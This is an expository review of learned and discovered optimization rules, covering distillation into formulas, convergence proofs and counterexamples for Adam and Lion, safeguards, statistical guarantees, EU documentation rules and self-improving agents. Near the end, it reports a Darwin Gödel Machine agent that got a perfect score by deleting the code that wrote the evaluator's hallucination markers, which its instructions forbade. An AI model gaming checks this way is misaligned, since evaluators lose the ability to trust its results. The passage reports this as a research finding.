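Symbolic distillation leaves the network closed and looks for a short formula that behaves like it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, ran learned optimizers on a task and recorded their inputs and outputs. An evolutionary search then looked for formulas that were both accurate and simple. For an optimizer of the 2016 type, with the latest 20 gradients as inputs, one result was

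$$\Delta\theta_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\mathrm{asinh}(t)}\left[\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\sinh(g_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i \tanh(g_{t-i})\right) - 1\right]$$

The factor in front shrinks over time and acts as a schedule. The sum over past gradients is a form of momentum. The function erfc falls smoothly from 2 to 0 as its input rises, which keeps the bracket between −1 and 1 and clips large gradients. The formula therefore limits every update to at most 0.013, and by step 100 the limit is about 0.00016.

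These limits hold for the formula, which only approximates the network on the recorded data. The network might take a larger step on unfamiliar gradients. To rely on the limits, people would have to train with the formula instead of the network.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on rules they already knew, and it recovered plain gradient descent exactly. For momentum, the formula it found accounted for 97% of the variance in the updates, and for Adam 89%, with some spurious terms. They also compared learned optimizers with their distilled formulas on a new network. In four cases, the formula's average loss was only 0.01 or 0.02 higher. In a fifth, where the optimizer had needed the most complex formula, it was 0.33 instead of 0.19, though results varied widely. Distillation may therefore be least accurate for the rules that are hardest to understand by other means.

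A distilled formula can also be a useful optimizer. One formula, after the researchers tuned its constants on ResNet-50, reached 95.40% accuracy on a set of small images, compared with 95.31% for SGD at the best of 12 settings.

### Readable rules and rules with many inputs

In 2025, Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of obtaining a rule for reinforcement learning. They meta-trained neural networks, copied those networks into other networks, distilled them into formulas, and asked a language model to write code. Their ratings for ease of reading are subjective:

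| Method | Ease of reading | Scaling to complex rules |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-train a network | Bad | Best |
| Copy it into another network | Bad | Good |
| Distil it into a formula | Medium | Bad |
| Ask a language model for code | Good | Medium |

Distillation worked for a network that replaces PPO's penalty on large policy changes and depends on only two underlying quantities. It struggled with an optimizer that had 8 inputs and failed on OPEN, which has about 20. The researchers did not try it on recurrent rules. A recurrent rule with 19 inputs would need 380 variables to cover 20 steps, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length.

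The failed formulas do show why it is useful to be able to read a rule. One distilled optimizer ends in a function that never returns a negative number, so it can push parameters in only one direction. One of the formulas for OPEN ignores the current gradient and moves every parameter by about −0.00041 plus some random noise. A reviewer could reject both without running them. The same formulas also contain needlessly complicated constants such as $\sin(\cos(\mathrm{relu}(-0.06)))$, which equals about 0.84.

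The language model, o3-mini, named its functions and explained each step in comments. The comments describe the intended purpose of the code, which may differ from what it does. One of the model's rules for OPEN performed very badly. It divides the update by a measure of a neuron's dormancy plus 0.0000001, so the update grows ten-million-fold if that measure is zero. According to its comment, the last step ensures numerical stability, but the code replaces infinite updates with updates of ten million.

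Another problem is visible only to someone who knows PPO. The language model wrote a new version of PPO's penalty that multiplies a nonnegative factor by the advantage and sets negative results to zero. The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected. PPO limits policy changes whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, but the new version has no penalty when it turned out worse. The code comment correctly says that the line enforces non-negativity but doesn't mention this consequence.

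Goldie and colleagues conclude that neural networks are practically the only option for rules with many inputs. They meta-learned each rule only once, and language models have improved greatly since o3-mini, so rules written as code may now handle more inputs than they found. If their conclusion still holds, the rules that use the most information are also the hardest for people to read.

### Lion's two lines

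When Lion's creators published its short formula in 2023, anyone could see what it computes at each step, but nobody had shown what problem those steps solve. Later that year, Lizhang Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, proved that Lion with weight decay $\lambda$ minimizes the loss under a constraint:

$$\min_\theta f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\theta_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \ \text{ for every parameter } i$$

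Part of this follows directly from the update. Weight decay multiplies a parameter by $1 - \alpha\lambda$, and the sign term then adds or subtracts $\alpha$, so

$$|\theta_t| \le (1-\alpha\lambda)\,|\theta_{t-1}| + \alpha$$

If the old value is within $1/\lambda$, the right-hand side is at most $1/\lambda$, so the parameter cannot leave that range. If it starts outside, its distance from the range shrinks to at most $1-\alpha\lambda$ times its previous value at each step. In a test on ResNet-18 with $\lambda = 10$, all the weights were within ±0.1 after about 200 steps.

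Showing that Lion also minimizes the loss within this range is harder, because the loss can rise from one step to the next. The researchers found a different quantity that only falls. With $m$ for a running average of the negative gradients and $c$ for a nonnegative constant, it is

$$H = f(\theta) + c\sum_i \left(|m_i| - \lambda\theta_i m_i\right)$$

Inside the range, $\lambda\theta_i$ lies between −1 and 1, so no term of the sum can be negative. The loss can rise for a while only if the sum falls by at least as much. This argument assumes very small steps, and the researchers analysed finite steps separately. For neural networks, the argument shows that training approaches a point where the loss is level or the limits block further progress, which need not be the best solution. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) adds a rate for finite steps, under which halving the bound on the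 remaining error takes 16 times as many steps, as with SGD.

The result changes what $\lambda$ means. Suppose the loss is $(x-1.5)^2$ and $\lambda$ is 0.5. An ordinary penalty of $\lambda x^2/2$ would move the best answer from 1.5 to 1.2. Lion's limit is $1/0.5 = 2$, so Lion still reaches 1.5. If $\lambda$ is 1.5, the limit is 0.67, and Lion stops there. Weight decay in Lion therefore changes the final answer only when the best answer lies beyond the limit. In an experiment with image classifiers, the final training loss began to rise only when $\lambda$ passed about 0.56. Someone who read $\lambda\theta$ in the code as a gentle pull towards zero would have expected a gradual change.

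People have also used hand-designed rules, such as Muon, before understanding them. Muon was already in use in 2025 when *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* used the theory developed for Lion to show that Muon's weight decay limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix.

### What a search record adds

An auditor can't tell from the code or the theory why a search kept a rule. That requires the tasks, the scores and the rejected candidates. For example, the best rule that the language model wrote for a recurrent version of OPEN is close to Adam and makes little use of the extra inputs. The code alone doesn't show whether those inputs were useless or the search had never tried them. Goldie and colleagues report that the winner appeared early, and that later candidates which used more of the inputs did much worse.

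A record can also show help that isn't visible in a score. The language model's optimizers ran with a learning rate that the researchers had tuned for a hand-designed optimizer in each test environment. The meta-trained networks had no such setting, so tuning on the test environments helped the language model's optimizers in the comparison.

For a meta-trained network, the closest equivalent to a list of rejected candidates is a series of weights saved during meta-training. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used such a series to track the learning rate and momentum of their linear regression optimizer, and compared them with the best values, which they had calculated by hand. This comparison can show what the outer loop is selecting for, but only on tasks simple enough for the best values to be known.

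Even with a complete record, it can be unclear how a rule works, as with the learning rates that AutoML-Zero's programs computed from the model's own weights. The record can also be too large to review by hand. A reviewer of one of Lion's searches would need software to pick out the informative programs.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU to document how they trained them. The Act's *Annex XI* sets the minimum contents, which include the training methods, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and what the model is meant to optimize. The level of detail depends on the model's size and risk. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the EU market on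 2 August 2025.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its *Model Documentation Form* recommends 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for key choices. The sample answer identifies the learning rule only as "the Adam optimizer", without a formula or settings.

Adam's name is almost enough to document it, because its formula is public and its behaviour is familiar. A provider could probably also enter just the name of a private learned optimizer, but the authorities would learn very little from it. Using a discovered rule is arguably a key design choice, which would oblige the provider to give a rationale. But neither the annex nor the form specifically lists the rule's code or weights, its meta-training tasks or its search record. The annex's extra requirements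 for models with systemic risk cover evaluations, adversarial testing and system architecture, with no mention of the learning rule.

The form's answers about the training process and design rationale are intended only for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which receive them only on request. They are not intended for companies that build products on the model. Only the model's provider has to fill in the form, so a company that publishes only an optimizer has nothing to document under this annex.

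## Proving that a learned optimizer converges

Unlike reading a rule or testing it, a proof can establish how the rule will behave on all untried problems that meet the proof's assumptions. The property usually proved is convergence, which means that the optimizer gets arbitrarily close to a solution if it runs for long enough. Gradient descent is guaranteed to converge under clear conditions, and Adam under narrower ones. Most guarantees for learned optimizers depend on a hand-designed rule that limits or replaces the network's updates.

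### The guarantee for gradient descent

The standard proof assumes that the loss is convex and smooth. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so there is no separate valley where training could get stuck. A smooth loss has curvature of at most some number $L$. With a step size of $1/L$, each step then lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla f\|^2/2L$. Song, Lin and Xu (2025), in *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent*, give the resulting rate as

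$$f(x_T) - f(x^\star) \le \frac{L R^2}{T}$$

where $x^\star$ is a solution and $R$ is its distance from the starting point. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss therefore takes at most $LR^2/\varepsilon$ steps. Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds a carefully chosen momentum, needs at most $\sqrt{2LR^2/\varepsilon}$. On a problem where gradient descent's limit is 10,000 steps, the accelerated method's limit is 142.

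If the curvature is also at least $\mu$ everywhere, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by at most $1-\mu/L$, which is called linear convergence. SGD has noisy gradients, so its step size has to shrink over time for the noise to average out. Without convexity, the proof shows only that the gradient becomes small, so gradient descent approaches a flat point of the loss, which may not be a good solution.

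### How Adam reaches the worst point

Kingma and Ba introduced Adam with a convergence proof, but Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, showed that the proof was wrong and gave a simple counterexample. A single parameter $x$ has to stay between −1 and 1. The loss is $Cx$ at one step and $-x$ at each of the next two, in a repeating cycle.

Let $C$ be 3. The three losses add up to $x$, so the best point is −1 and the worst is 1. Reddi and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0, so Adam uses only the latest gradient $g$, and $\beta_2$ to $1/(1+C^2)$, which is 0.1 here. Adam therefore updates $v$ to $0.1v + 0.9g^2$ and changes $x$ by $-\alpha g/\sqrt v$. After a few rounds, $v$ settles into a cycle:

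| Gradient | SGD's change | Adam's $v$ | Adam's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $-3\alpha$ | 8.21 | $-1.05\alpha$ |
| −1 | $+\alpha$ | 1.72 | $+0.76\alpha$ |
| −1 | $+\alpha$ | 1.07 | $+0.97\alpha$ |
| Whole round | $-\alpha$ | | $+0.68\alpha$ |

SGD moves towards −1, while Adam moves towards 1 and stays there. From then on, Adam's total loss in every round is 2 higher than at the best point. Shrinking the step size over time doesn't help, because Adam still drifts in the same direction.

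The large gradient raises $v$, which shrinks its own step almost to the size of the others. By the time the small gradients arrive, the large one's contribution to $v$ has mostly decayed. Kingma and Ba's proof assumed that $\alpha/\sqrt v$ never increases, which is false for Adam. Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, a variant that divides by the square root of the largest $v$ so far. In the example, the largest $v$ is always 8.21, so $x$ moves by $-0.35\alpha$ per round, in the right direction. AMSGrad has a convergence proof for convex problems, but Adam is still more widely used.

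### How much the counterexample matters

With its default $\beta_2$ of 0.999, Adam solves this problem because $v$ hardly changes within a round. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, including the usual ones, Adam fails on some convex problem. In a simulation with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, Adam went to the worst point when given one slope of 1010 followed by a hundred slopes of −10.

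*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, July 2026) extends the result to every choice of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and to AdamW and Muon. It reuses the three-step pattern, with a large slope only slightly above 2. At $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the values used to train GPT-3 and Llama 2, Adam fails on this pattern only if the large slope is below about 2.003. Its average loss is then less than 0.002 above the best possible. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for all problems, but at ordinary settings Adam does only slightly worse than the best possible on the example that proves it.

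These counterexamples fix Adam's settings first and then pick a problem on which they fail, whereas people usually start with a problem and tune the settings to it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, proved that Adam converges on smooth problems, including nonconvex ones, if $\beta_2$ is large enough for the problem and $\beta_1$ is below $\sqrt{\beta_2}$. Smaller batches require a larger $\beta_2$. If $\beta_2$ is too small, Adam can diverge to infinity. Even when the conditions for convergence hold, Adam approaches a flat point only if the gradient noise vanishes there, and otherwise only gets near one. Their experiments with 2,500 combinations of settings on two image datasets were consistent with this. A large $\beta_2$ gave low error with almost any $\beta_1$, while small values of both gave an error about 1.4 times as large.

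### A safeguard around a learned rule

No similar condition is known for the weights of a network like VeLO's. One way to get a guarantee anyway is to let the network propose updates and reject the bad ones. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, pair a learned rule with a fallback $T$ that provably converges, such as gradient descent. The distance $\|x - T(x)\|$ that the fallback would move from a point $x$ also serves as a measure of progress, since it is zero only at a solution. Each step works as follows:

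1. The learned rule proposes a new point $y$.
2. The safeguard computes $\|y - T(y)\|$ and compares it with a reference value $\mu_k$, which starts at the fallback's first movement.
3. If the distance is at most $0.99\mu_k$, the algorithm moves to $y$. Otherwise, it moves to $T(x_k)$.
4. If there has been enough progress, the safeguard lowers the reference value, for example by a fixed factor.

The learned step size of 5/9 from the one-weight example illustrates the safeguard. It worked well on losses $ax^2/2$ with a curvature $a$ of 1 or 2, but diverged when the curvature was above 3.6. Suppose the fallback is gradient descent with a step size of 1/5, and $x$ starts at 1. With curvature 4, the fallback would move $x$ by 0.8. The learned rule would take $x$ to −1.22, where the fallback's next movement would be 0.98. Because that movement is larger, the safeguard rejects the learned step,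 and the fallback takes $x$ to 0.2 instead. With curvature 1, the learned rule would take $x$ to 0.44, which reduces the fallback's movement from 0.2 to 0.09. The safeguard accepts this step, which lands much closer to the minimum at 0 than the fallback's own step to 0.8.

The proof considers two cases. If the safeguard accepts infinitely many proposals, the reference value goes to zero, and so does the fallback's movement. Fallback steps between acceptances can't undo this progress, because they never increase the measure. If the safeguard accepts only finitely many proposals, every step after the last acceptance is a fallback step, and the fallback converges.

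In tests on problems like those in training, most of the learned rules needed multiple orders of magnitude less computation than the hand-designed methods. One task was to recover a list of 500 numbers, mostly zeros, from 250 noisy measurements. When Heaton and colleagues doubled the share of nonzero numbers and increased their spread, the learned rule diverged on its own but converged with the safeguard, which stepped in only at steps 2, 7 and 12. On another type of problem, the safeguard rejected about half the proposals at step 3 and none at step 7.

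The proof uses no property of the network, so it would also hold for a network with random weights. The safeguard would then reject almost every proposal, and the user would run the network's computations but only get the old rule's speed. How often the safeguard rejects proposals is therefore as important to report as the guarantee. A learned rule may need to get worse for a few steps to do better in the end, and too strict a test would prevent this, so Heaton and colleagues also allow reference values that average over earlier progress. But if the test is too lenient, the algorithm can oscillate and converge slowly.

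A guard's intervention can also leave the learned optimizer unsuited to the rest of the problem, as Wang, Kirsch and colleagues note in *Continually Adapting Optimizers Improve Meta-Generalization*. VeLO has a similar weakness, since the loss spiked when it took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained. Meta Guard, the method Wang and colleagues propose, keeps adapting the learned optimizer to the problem, and it did better than the other methods in their experiments. A guarantee that comes from the fallback can still hold after this adaptation, but tests of the original learned optimizer may no longer apply because its weights have changed.

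### Updates that converge by design

Designers can make bad updates impossible instead of rejecting them. Song and colleagues let a network set only the step sizes of gradient descent, a separate one for each parameter. The network's last operation keeps every step size between 0 and $2/L$, and no step in that range can raise a smooth loss. The network could still set step sizes so close to zero that training stalls, so this limit does not by itself guarantee convergence. On their quadratic problems, the trained network got up to 50% closer to the best loss than plain gradient descent.

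Building a restriction into the design is more dependable than relying on training to satisfy it. An earlier guarantee for a learned solver held only if the solver's weights and intermediate solutions met certain conditions. Song and colleagues checked these conditions in trained networks and found frequent violations, so the guarantee often didn't apply in practice.

A design can also give the network more freedom. In 2024, Martin and Furieri described all the terms that can be added to gradient descent on a smooth loss without losing convergence to flat points, even if the loss isn't convex. In tests on training neural networks, their learned rule beat finely tuned Adam. Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, did the same for linear convergence. Their update is

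$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\nabla F(x_t) + v_t, \qquad v_t = p(t)\,\gamma^t \tanh(D_t)$$

The network's output $D_t$ sets the direction of the extra term $v_t$. The tanh limits the size of its entries, and the factor $p(t)\gamma^t$, a polynomial times a shrinking exponential, forces $v_t$ towards zero. The network can therefore have a large influence early on but almost none later.

Suppose gradient descent on its own cuts the distance to the solution by 10% per step, so $\gamma = 0.9$, and the starting distance is 1. Let $p(t) = 1$, and suppose that the network always pushes directly away from the solution. After $t$ steps, the distance is at most

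$$0.9^t + t \times 0.9^{t-1}$$

After 100 steps, this is 0.003, about 112 times the distance without the network. But the exponential soon outweighs the factor $t$, so the algorithm needs only 149 steps to get as close as gradient descent does in 100. The worst possible network would require about 50% more steps here, and a good one could save many.

Martin and colleagues also proved the converse. Apart from some pathological cases, every algorithm with this rate of convergence can be written as gradient descent plus such a term, so the restriction excludes no useful algorithm with the same guarantee. They report significant speed-ups on difficult systems of linear equations and a control problem.

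But the guaranteed rate can be very slow. For the broadest class of smooth losses they consider for gradient descent, which includes some nonconvex ones, $\gamma = \sqrt{1-\mu^2/L^2}$, where $\mu$ measures how strongly the gradient points away from the nearest solution. If $L$ is 100 times $\mu$, halving the distance to the nearest solution could take about 14,000 steps.

Celo2's fixed-size updates don't provide this kind of guarantee, because they leave the direction to the network.

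### Worst cases after a fixed number of steps

A guarantee of eventual convergence is of little use to a controller that has milliseconds to solve each problem. The controller needs a bound on the error after, say, 20 steps. Such a bound can also allow updates that a strict safeguard would reject.

Suppose an algorithm takes two gradient steps on a loss $ax^2/2$, where the curvature $a$ can be anywhere from 1 to 9. If both steps have the same size, the best choice is 0.2, which leaves at most 64% of the distance to the minimum. Step sizes of 0.1277 and 0.4605 leave at most 47%. When the curvature is 9, the longer step multiplies the distance by 3.1 and the shorter one multiplies it by 0.15. A test that required progress at every step would reject the longer step, even though the pair has a better worst case than two equal steps.

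Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, learn such sequences for more general convex problems. For gradient descent, their rule has two learned numbers per step, a step size $\alpha_k$ and a momentum value $\beta_k$:

$$y_{k+1} = z_k - \alpha_k\nabla f(z_k), \qquad z_{k+1} = y_{k+1} + \beta_k\,(y_{k+1}-y_k)$$

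They find the worst case with a technique called performance estimation. A run of $K$ steps depends only on the loss values and gradients at the points it visits, so they don't need to search through every smooth convex loss. A finite set of inequalities describes which values and gradients such a loss could produce. Finding the worst combination is then a semidefinite program, a type of problem that standard software can solve. The answer holds for every loss in the class, however many variables it has.

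Training minimizes the average error on sample problems and adds a penalty when the worst case exceeds a chosen target. Ten sample problems were enough for training in each experiment, although every problem had at least 500 variables. Sambharya and colleagues report much better solutions within a fixed number of steps. But the learned rule is very limited, because its numbers are the same for every problem and don't change with the problem's gradients.

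Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues (2026), in *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling*, kept the networks and bounded the effect of their errors instead. Their method splits the variables into two groups and has networks approximately optimize each group in turn. If $\Delta_k$ is the error the networks make in round $k$, the final loss satisfies

$$F_K - F^\star \le \rho^K\Phi_0 + c\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho^{K-k}\Delta_k$$

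where $\Phi_0$ depends on the starting point, $c$ is a constant, and $\rho$ is below 1. With $\rho = 0.8$, an error made ten rounds before the end counts only 11% as much as one made in the last round. At the same accuracy, the method was 5 to 13 times faster than a hand-designed one at reconstructing medical scans and filling in missing data, and up to 30 times faster after further training. But nothing forces the networks' errors to shrink to zero, so the method may stop short of the best solution.

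### Proofs that a computer has checked

Adam's original convergence proof contained a mistake, which is a good reason to check such proofs by computer. In 2026, researchers checked proofs for newly discovered optimizers with Lean 4, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically.

In August, Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, described a system called AutoOPT. It first uses performance estimation to find the numerical step sizes with the best worst case. A language model then proposes a general formula for them and a convergence proof, Lean checks the proof, and people interpret the result. For one method, previously available only as lists of numbers, the system found a formula and proved that

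$$f(x_N) - f(x^\star) \le 4\left(1-\sqrt{\mu/L}\right)^{2N}\left(f(x_0)-f(x^\star)\right)$$

If $L$ is 100 times $\mu$, 100 steps are guaranteed to reduce the error to about three billionths of its starting value. With gradient descent, the same number of steps is only guaranteed to reduce it to 37% of its starting value. AutoOPT also discovered a new method for making the gradient small, with a guarantee about 1.35 times better than the previous best.

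*LongTails* (Tyurin, Pham and colleagues, November 2026) reports more than 100 new convergence results that AI agents found and Lean checked. People or agents first write a setup, which specifies the class of problems, the information available to the algorithm and the required accuracy. The agents then look for an algorithm and prove how many gradients it needs. The algorithm can use the public information in the setup, but it must be fixed before the particular loss is revealed, so it can't have the answer built in.

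One result concerns Adam on smooth, nonconvex losses with heavy-tailed noise, where a few gradients are extremely large. Halving the target gradient size takes up to 16 times as many steps with ordinary noise, and can take 32 times as many or more when the noise is heavy enough to have infinite variance.

Lean can't check whether a setup describes the problem people care about, so Tyurin and colleagues checked this by hand, along with whether each result was new. The theorems also assume exact arithmetic, but real training uses rounded numbers.

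Other work in November applied Lean to related proofs. *Lean-PEP* (2026) turns worst-case certificates from performance estimation into formally verified bounds. *BFGS on Convex Nonsmooth Functions* (2026) gives verified proofs of both convergence and failure for BFGS, an older hand-designed method. No neural-network optimizer, such as Celo2 or VeLO, seems to have a machine-checked convergence proof yet.

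### Why the guarantees stop short of large models

A large model's loss is not convex, and nobody knows a useful limit on its curvature in advance. *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (2022) includes experiments on training an image classifier, but its convergence theorems assume a smooth loss that is strictly or strongly convex.

Noise is another obstacle. Heaton and colleagues' safeguard needs an exact measure of progress, but each step of large-model training uses only a small batch of data. Even at a perfect solution for the whole dataset, the gradient on one batch is usually not zero, so the safeguard could reject a good update or accept a bad one by chance. Heaton and colleagues left noisy gradients to future work.

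Martin and Furieri's 2024 result covers nonconvex losses, but it guarantees only that training converges in the long run to a point where the gradient is zero, and people usually stop training a large model well before it reaches one. Convergence also doesn't determine how the trained model behaves, since two rules can converge to the same loss and produce models that respond differently to new inputs.

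## Testing a rule before it is used

Convergence proofs don't yet cover the training of large models, so people who want to train one with a discovered rule have to rely mostly on tests. A test can show roughly how often a rule fails, but only on tasks like those tested.

### No failures in 300 tasks

Suppose someone freezes a learned optimizer and decides that a run fails if its final loss is worse than Adam's. They draw 300 tasks independently and at random from the tasks on which people will use the optimizer, and no run fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is

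$$(1-p)^{300}$$

The chance of passing the test falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.00994. An optimizer that fails on more than about 1% of tasks would therefore pass less than 5% of the time, which is what a 95% upper bound of 1% means.

When no run fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on a rule's failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 training runs. With three failures in 300 runs, the bound is about 2.6%. If people try ten rules on the same 300 tasks and keep one that never failed, its bound rises from about 1% to 1.75%, because any of the ten could have passed by luck.

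Sampling can give much more useful guarantees than worst-case theory for hand-designed rules too. In *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, Sambharya and Stellato (2024) ran a standard solver on 1,000 blurred images of letters. This let them guarantee, with over 99% confidence, that the solver reaches a set tolerance within 508 iterations on 99% of such problems. The observed figure was 320 iterations, and their estimate of the worst-case guarantee was 80,932.

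A bound on how often a rule fails does not limit how badly it fails. *A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms* (Ochs and Sucker, 2024) gives an example where 99% of tasks have the same curvature and 1% have a much higher one. If the curvatures are 1 and 100, gradient descent with a step size of 1 solves the common tasks in one step, but on the rare ones it multiplies the distance to the minimum by 99 at every step. The best step size for the worst case, 2/101, converges on both kinds of task but reduces the distance by only about 2% per step. The larger step size is reasonable if someone will notice a diverging run and restart it. A test on 300 tasks would include no rare tasks about 5% of the time.

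### PAC-Bayes bounds

The simple bound requires tasks that played no part in meta-training. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allow people to use the same tasks for training and for the guarantee, in return for a penalty. Sucker and Ochs (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, applied them to learned step sizes and momentum, and showed how to trade a lower probability of convergence for more speed. A later version by Ochs and Sucker has a simple form:

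$$R(\rho) \le \hat R(\rho) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\lambda^2B^2}{2N}\right]$$

The bound applies to an optimizer whose weights the user draws at random from a learned distribution $\rho$. Its terms are:

- $R(\rho)$ is the average score on new tasks, where lower is better. The score could be the failure rate or the number of steps needed.
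- $\hat R(\rho)$ is the average score on the $N$ training tasks.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ measures how far training has moved the distribution from a starting distribution $\pi$, which people chose without looking at these tasks.
- $\varepsilon$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong.
- $B$ is the largest possible score, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant that people fix in advance.

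For a failure rate, $B=1$. With 10,000 tasks, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a divergence of 5 and $\lambda = 400$, the failure rate on new tasks is at most 4 percentage points above the rate in training. With a divergence of 5,000, this margin grows to 100 points even with the best $\lambda$, so the bound is useless.

The outer loop can minimize the right-hand side directly because every term in it can be computed or estimated. A change to the weights then helps only if it improves the training score by more than it increases the penalty. Sambharya and Stellato trained optimizers this way with a tighter version of the bound, replacing the count of failures with a smooth function that has a gradient. But training often shrank the penalty to almost nothing by leaving the weights near zero, so they added a term that kept the penalty close to a chosen target.

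In one experiment, the optimizers had ten steps to recover a list of 512 numbers, mostly zeros, from 256 noisy measurements. Training used 50,000 such problems. The table gives the squared error, relative to the squared size of the true list, that each method achieved or beat on 90% of problems:

| Method | Learned weights | Error on test problems | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA (hand-designed) | 0 | 98% | |
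| FISTA (hand-designed) | 0 | 69% | |
| LISTA | 3.9 million | 74% | 100% |
| TiLISTA | 131,092 | 0.09% | 0.16% |
| ALISTA | 20 | 0.11% | 0.32% |
| GLISTA | 50 | 0.008% | 0.013% |

Three of the four guarantees are far better than what the hand-designed methods achieved. The fourth, for LISTA, is worthless, and Sambharya and Stellato attribute this to LISTA's very many weights. TiLISTA also has many weights, but its starting distribution was centred on a matrix computed in advance, so training probably had less to change. Nobody seems to have published such a guarantee for VeLO or Celo2. Celo2's roughly 200 weights might keep the penalty small, but each task would be a whole training run instead of ten short steps.

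### Larger, longer and adversarial tasks

All these bounds assume that future tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which is false when people move to larger models. If VeLO's 83 test tasks had been drawn at random from the tasks people care about, beating tuned Adam on all 83 would have put a 95% upper bound of 3.5% on how often it loses. But VeLO falls behind on large models, and testing it on more small tasks would not have revealed this.

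A bound on the loss after 2,000 steps does not apply to the loss after 50,000, and Sucker, Fadili and Ochs (2024), in *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, note that learned optimizers often work poorly beyond the number of steps they were trained for. The formula also requires a largest possible score, so Ochs and Sucker cap the number of steps to a solution in order to bound it. A run that would finish one step after the cap then gets the same score as one that never finishes. People can fix this by testing at the full length, if they have enough compute.

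A low failure rate on randomly drawn tasks gives little protection against an adversary, who will look for tasks among the 1% on which the bound allows failure. Even without an adversary, a reinforcement learning rule changes what data its agent sees next, so the agent's later situations are not independent draws. Protection against chosen tasks requires a guarantee for every task in a class, such as the one a safeguard provides.

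### Proof or benchmark score

Mistakes can build up when a system changes its own code, because the changed system also makes the next change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) set the strictest standard for accepting such changes. A Gödel machine starts with a program for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, code, environment and utility, such as total future reward. It rewrites itself only after proving that doing so now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. That alternative includes continuing to search for something better, so an accepted change is the best available one according to the axioms.

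A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove, and a real machine would also run out of time before proving many of the provable ones. The machine also needs a correct formal description of its environment, which people don't have for most practical tasks.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice and use benchmark scores instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

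The system keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores no higher than its parent. Scores affect only which agents make further changes. This leniency helped, because the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent gain was specific to the search tasks. The improvements also carried over to another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose SWE-bench score rose from 19% to 59.5%.

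In another run, the aim was to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had never used. The evaluator detected invented results using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions forbade changing them. A Gödel machine might have done the same if its utility had been the evaluator's score, because it could have proved that removing the markers was an improvement.

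### Statistical tests as a middle standard

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept a change only if it passes a statistical test on fresh data. The $k$-th test may wrongly accept a change with a probability of at most

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With $\delta = 5\%$, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The sum stays below 5% however many tests follow, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%. But later tests become harder to pass, and the system may reject real improvements.

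Wu and colleagues tested this in 2,000 simulated runs with 40 proposed changes each. In 76.5% of runs, accepting any change that scored better on eight sampled tasks let through at least one that wasn't an improvement. The statistical standard let none through but needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change at the ordinary 5% significance level also let none through and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the statistical standard, so the experiment doesn't show that the shrinking allowance was necessary.

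Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change at all. They tested agents that revise the software around a language model. When the agents accepted any change with a higher score, 45.59% of accepted changes were inferior, compared with 2.78% under the new method. The guarantee holds only if the bias from reusing validation tasks stays within an assumed limit.

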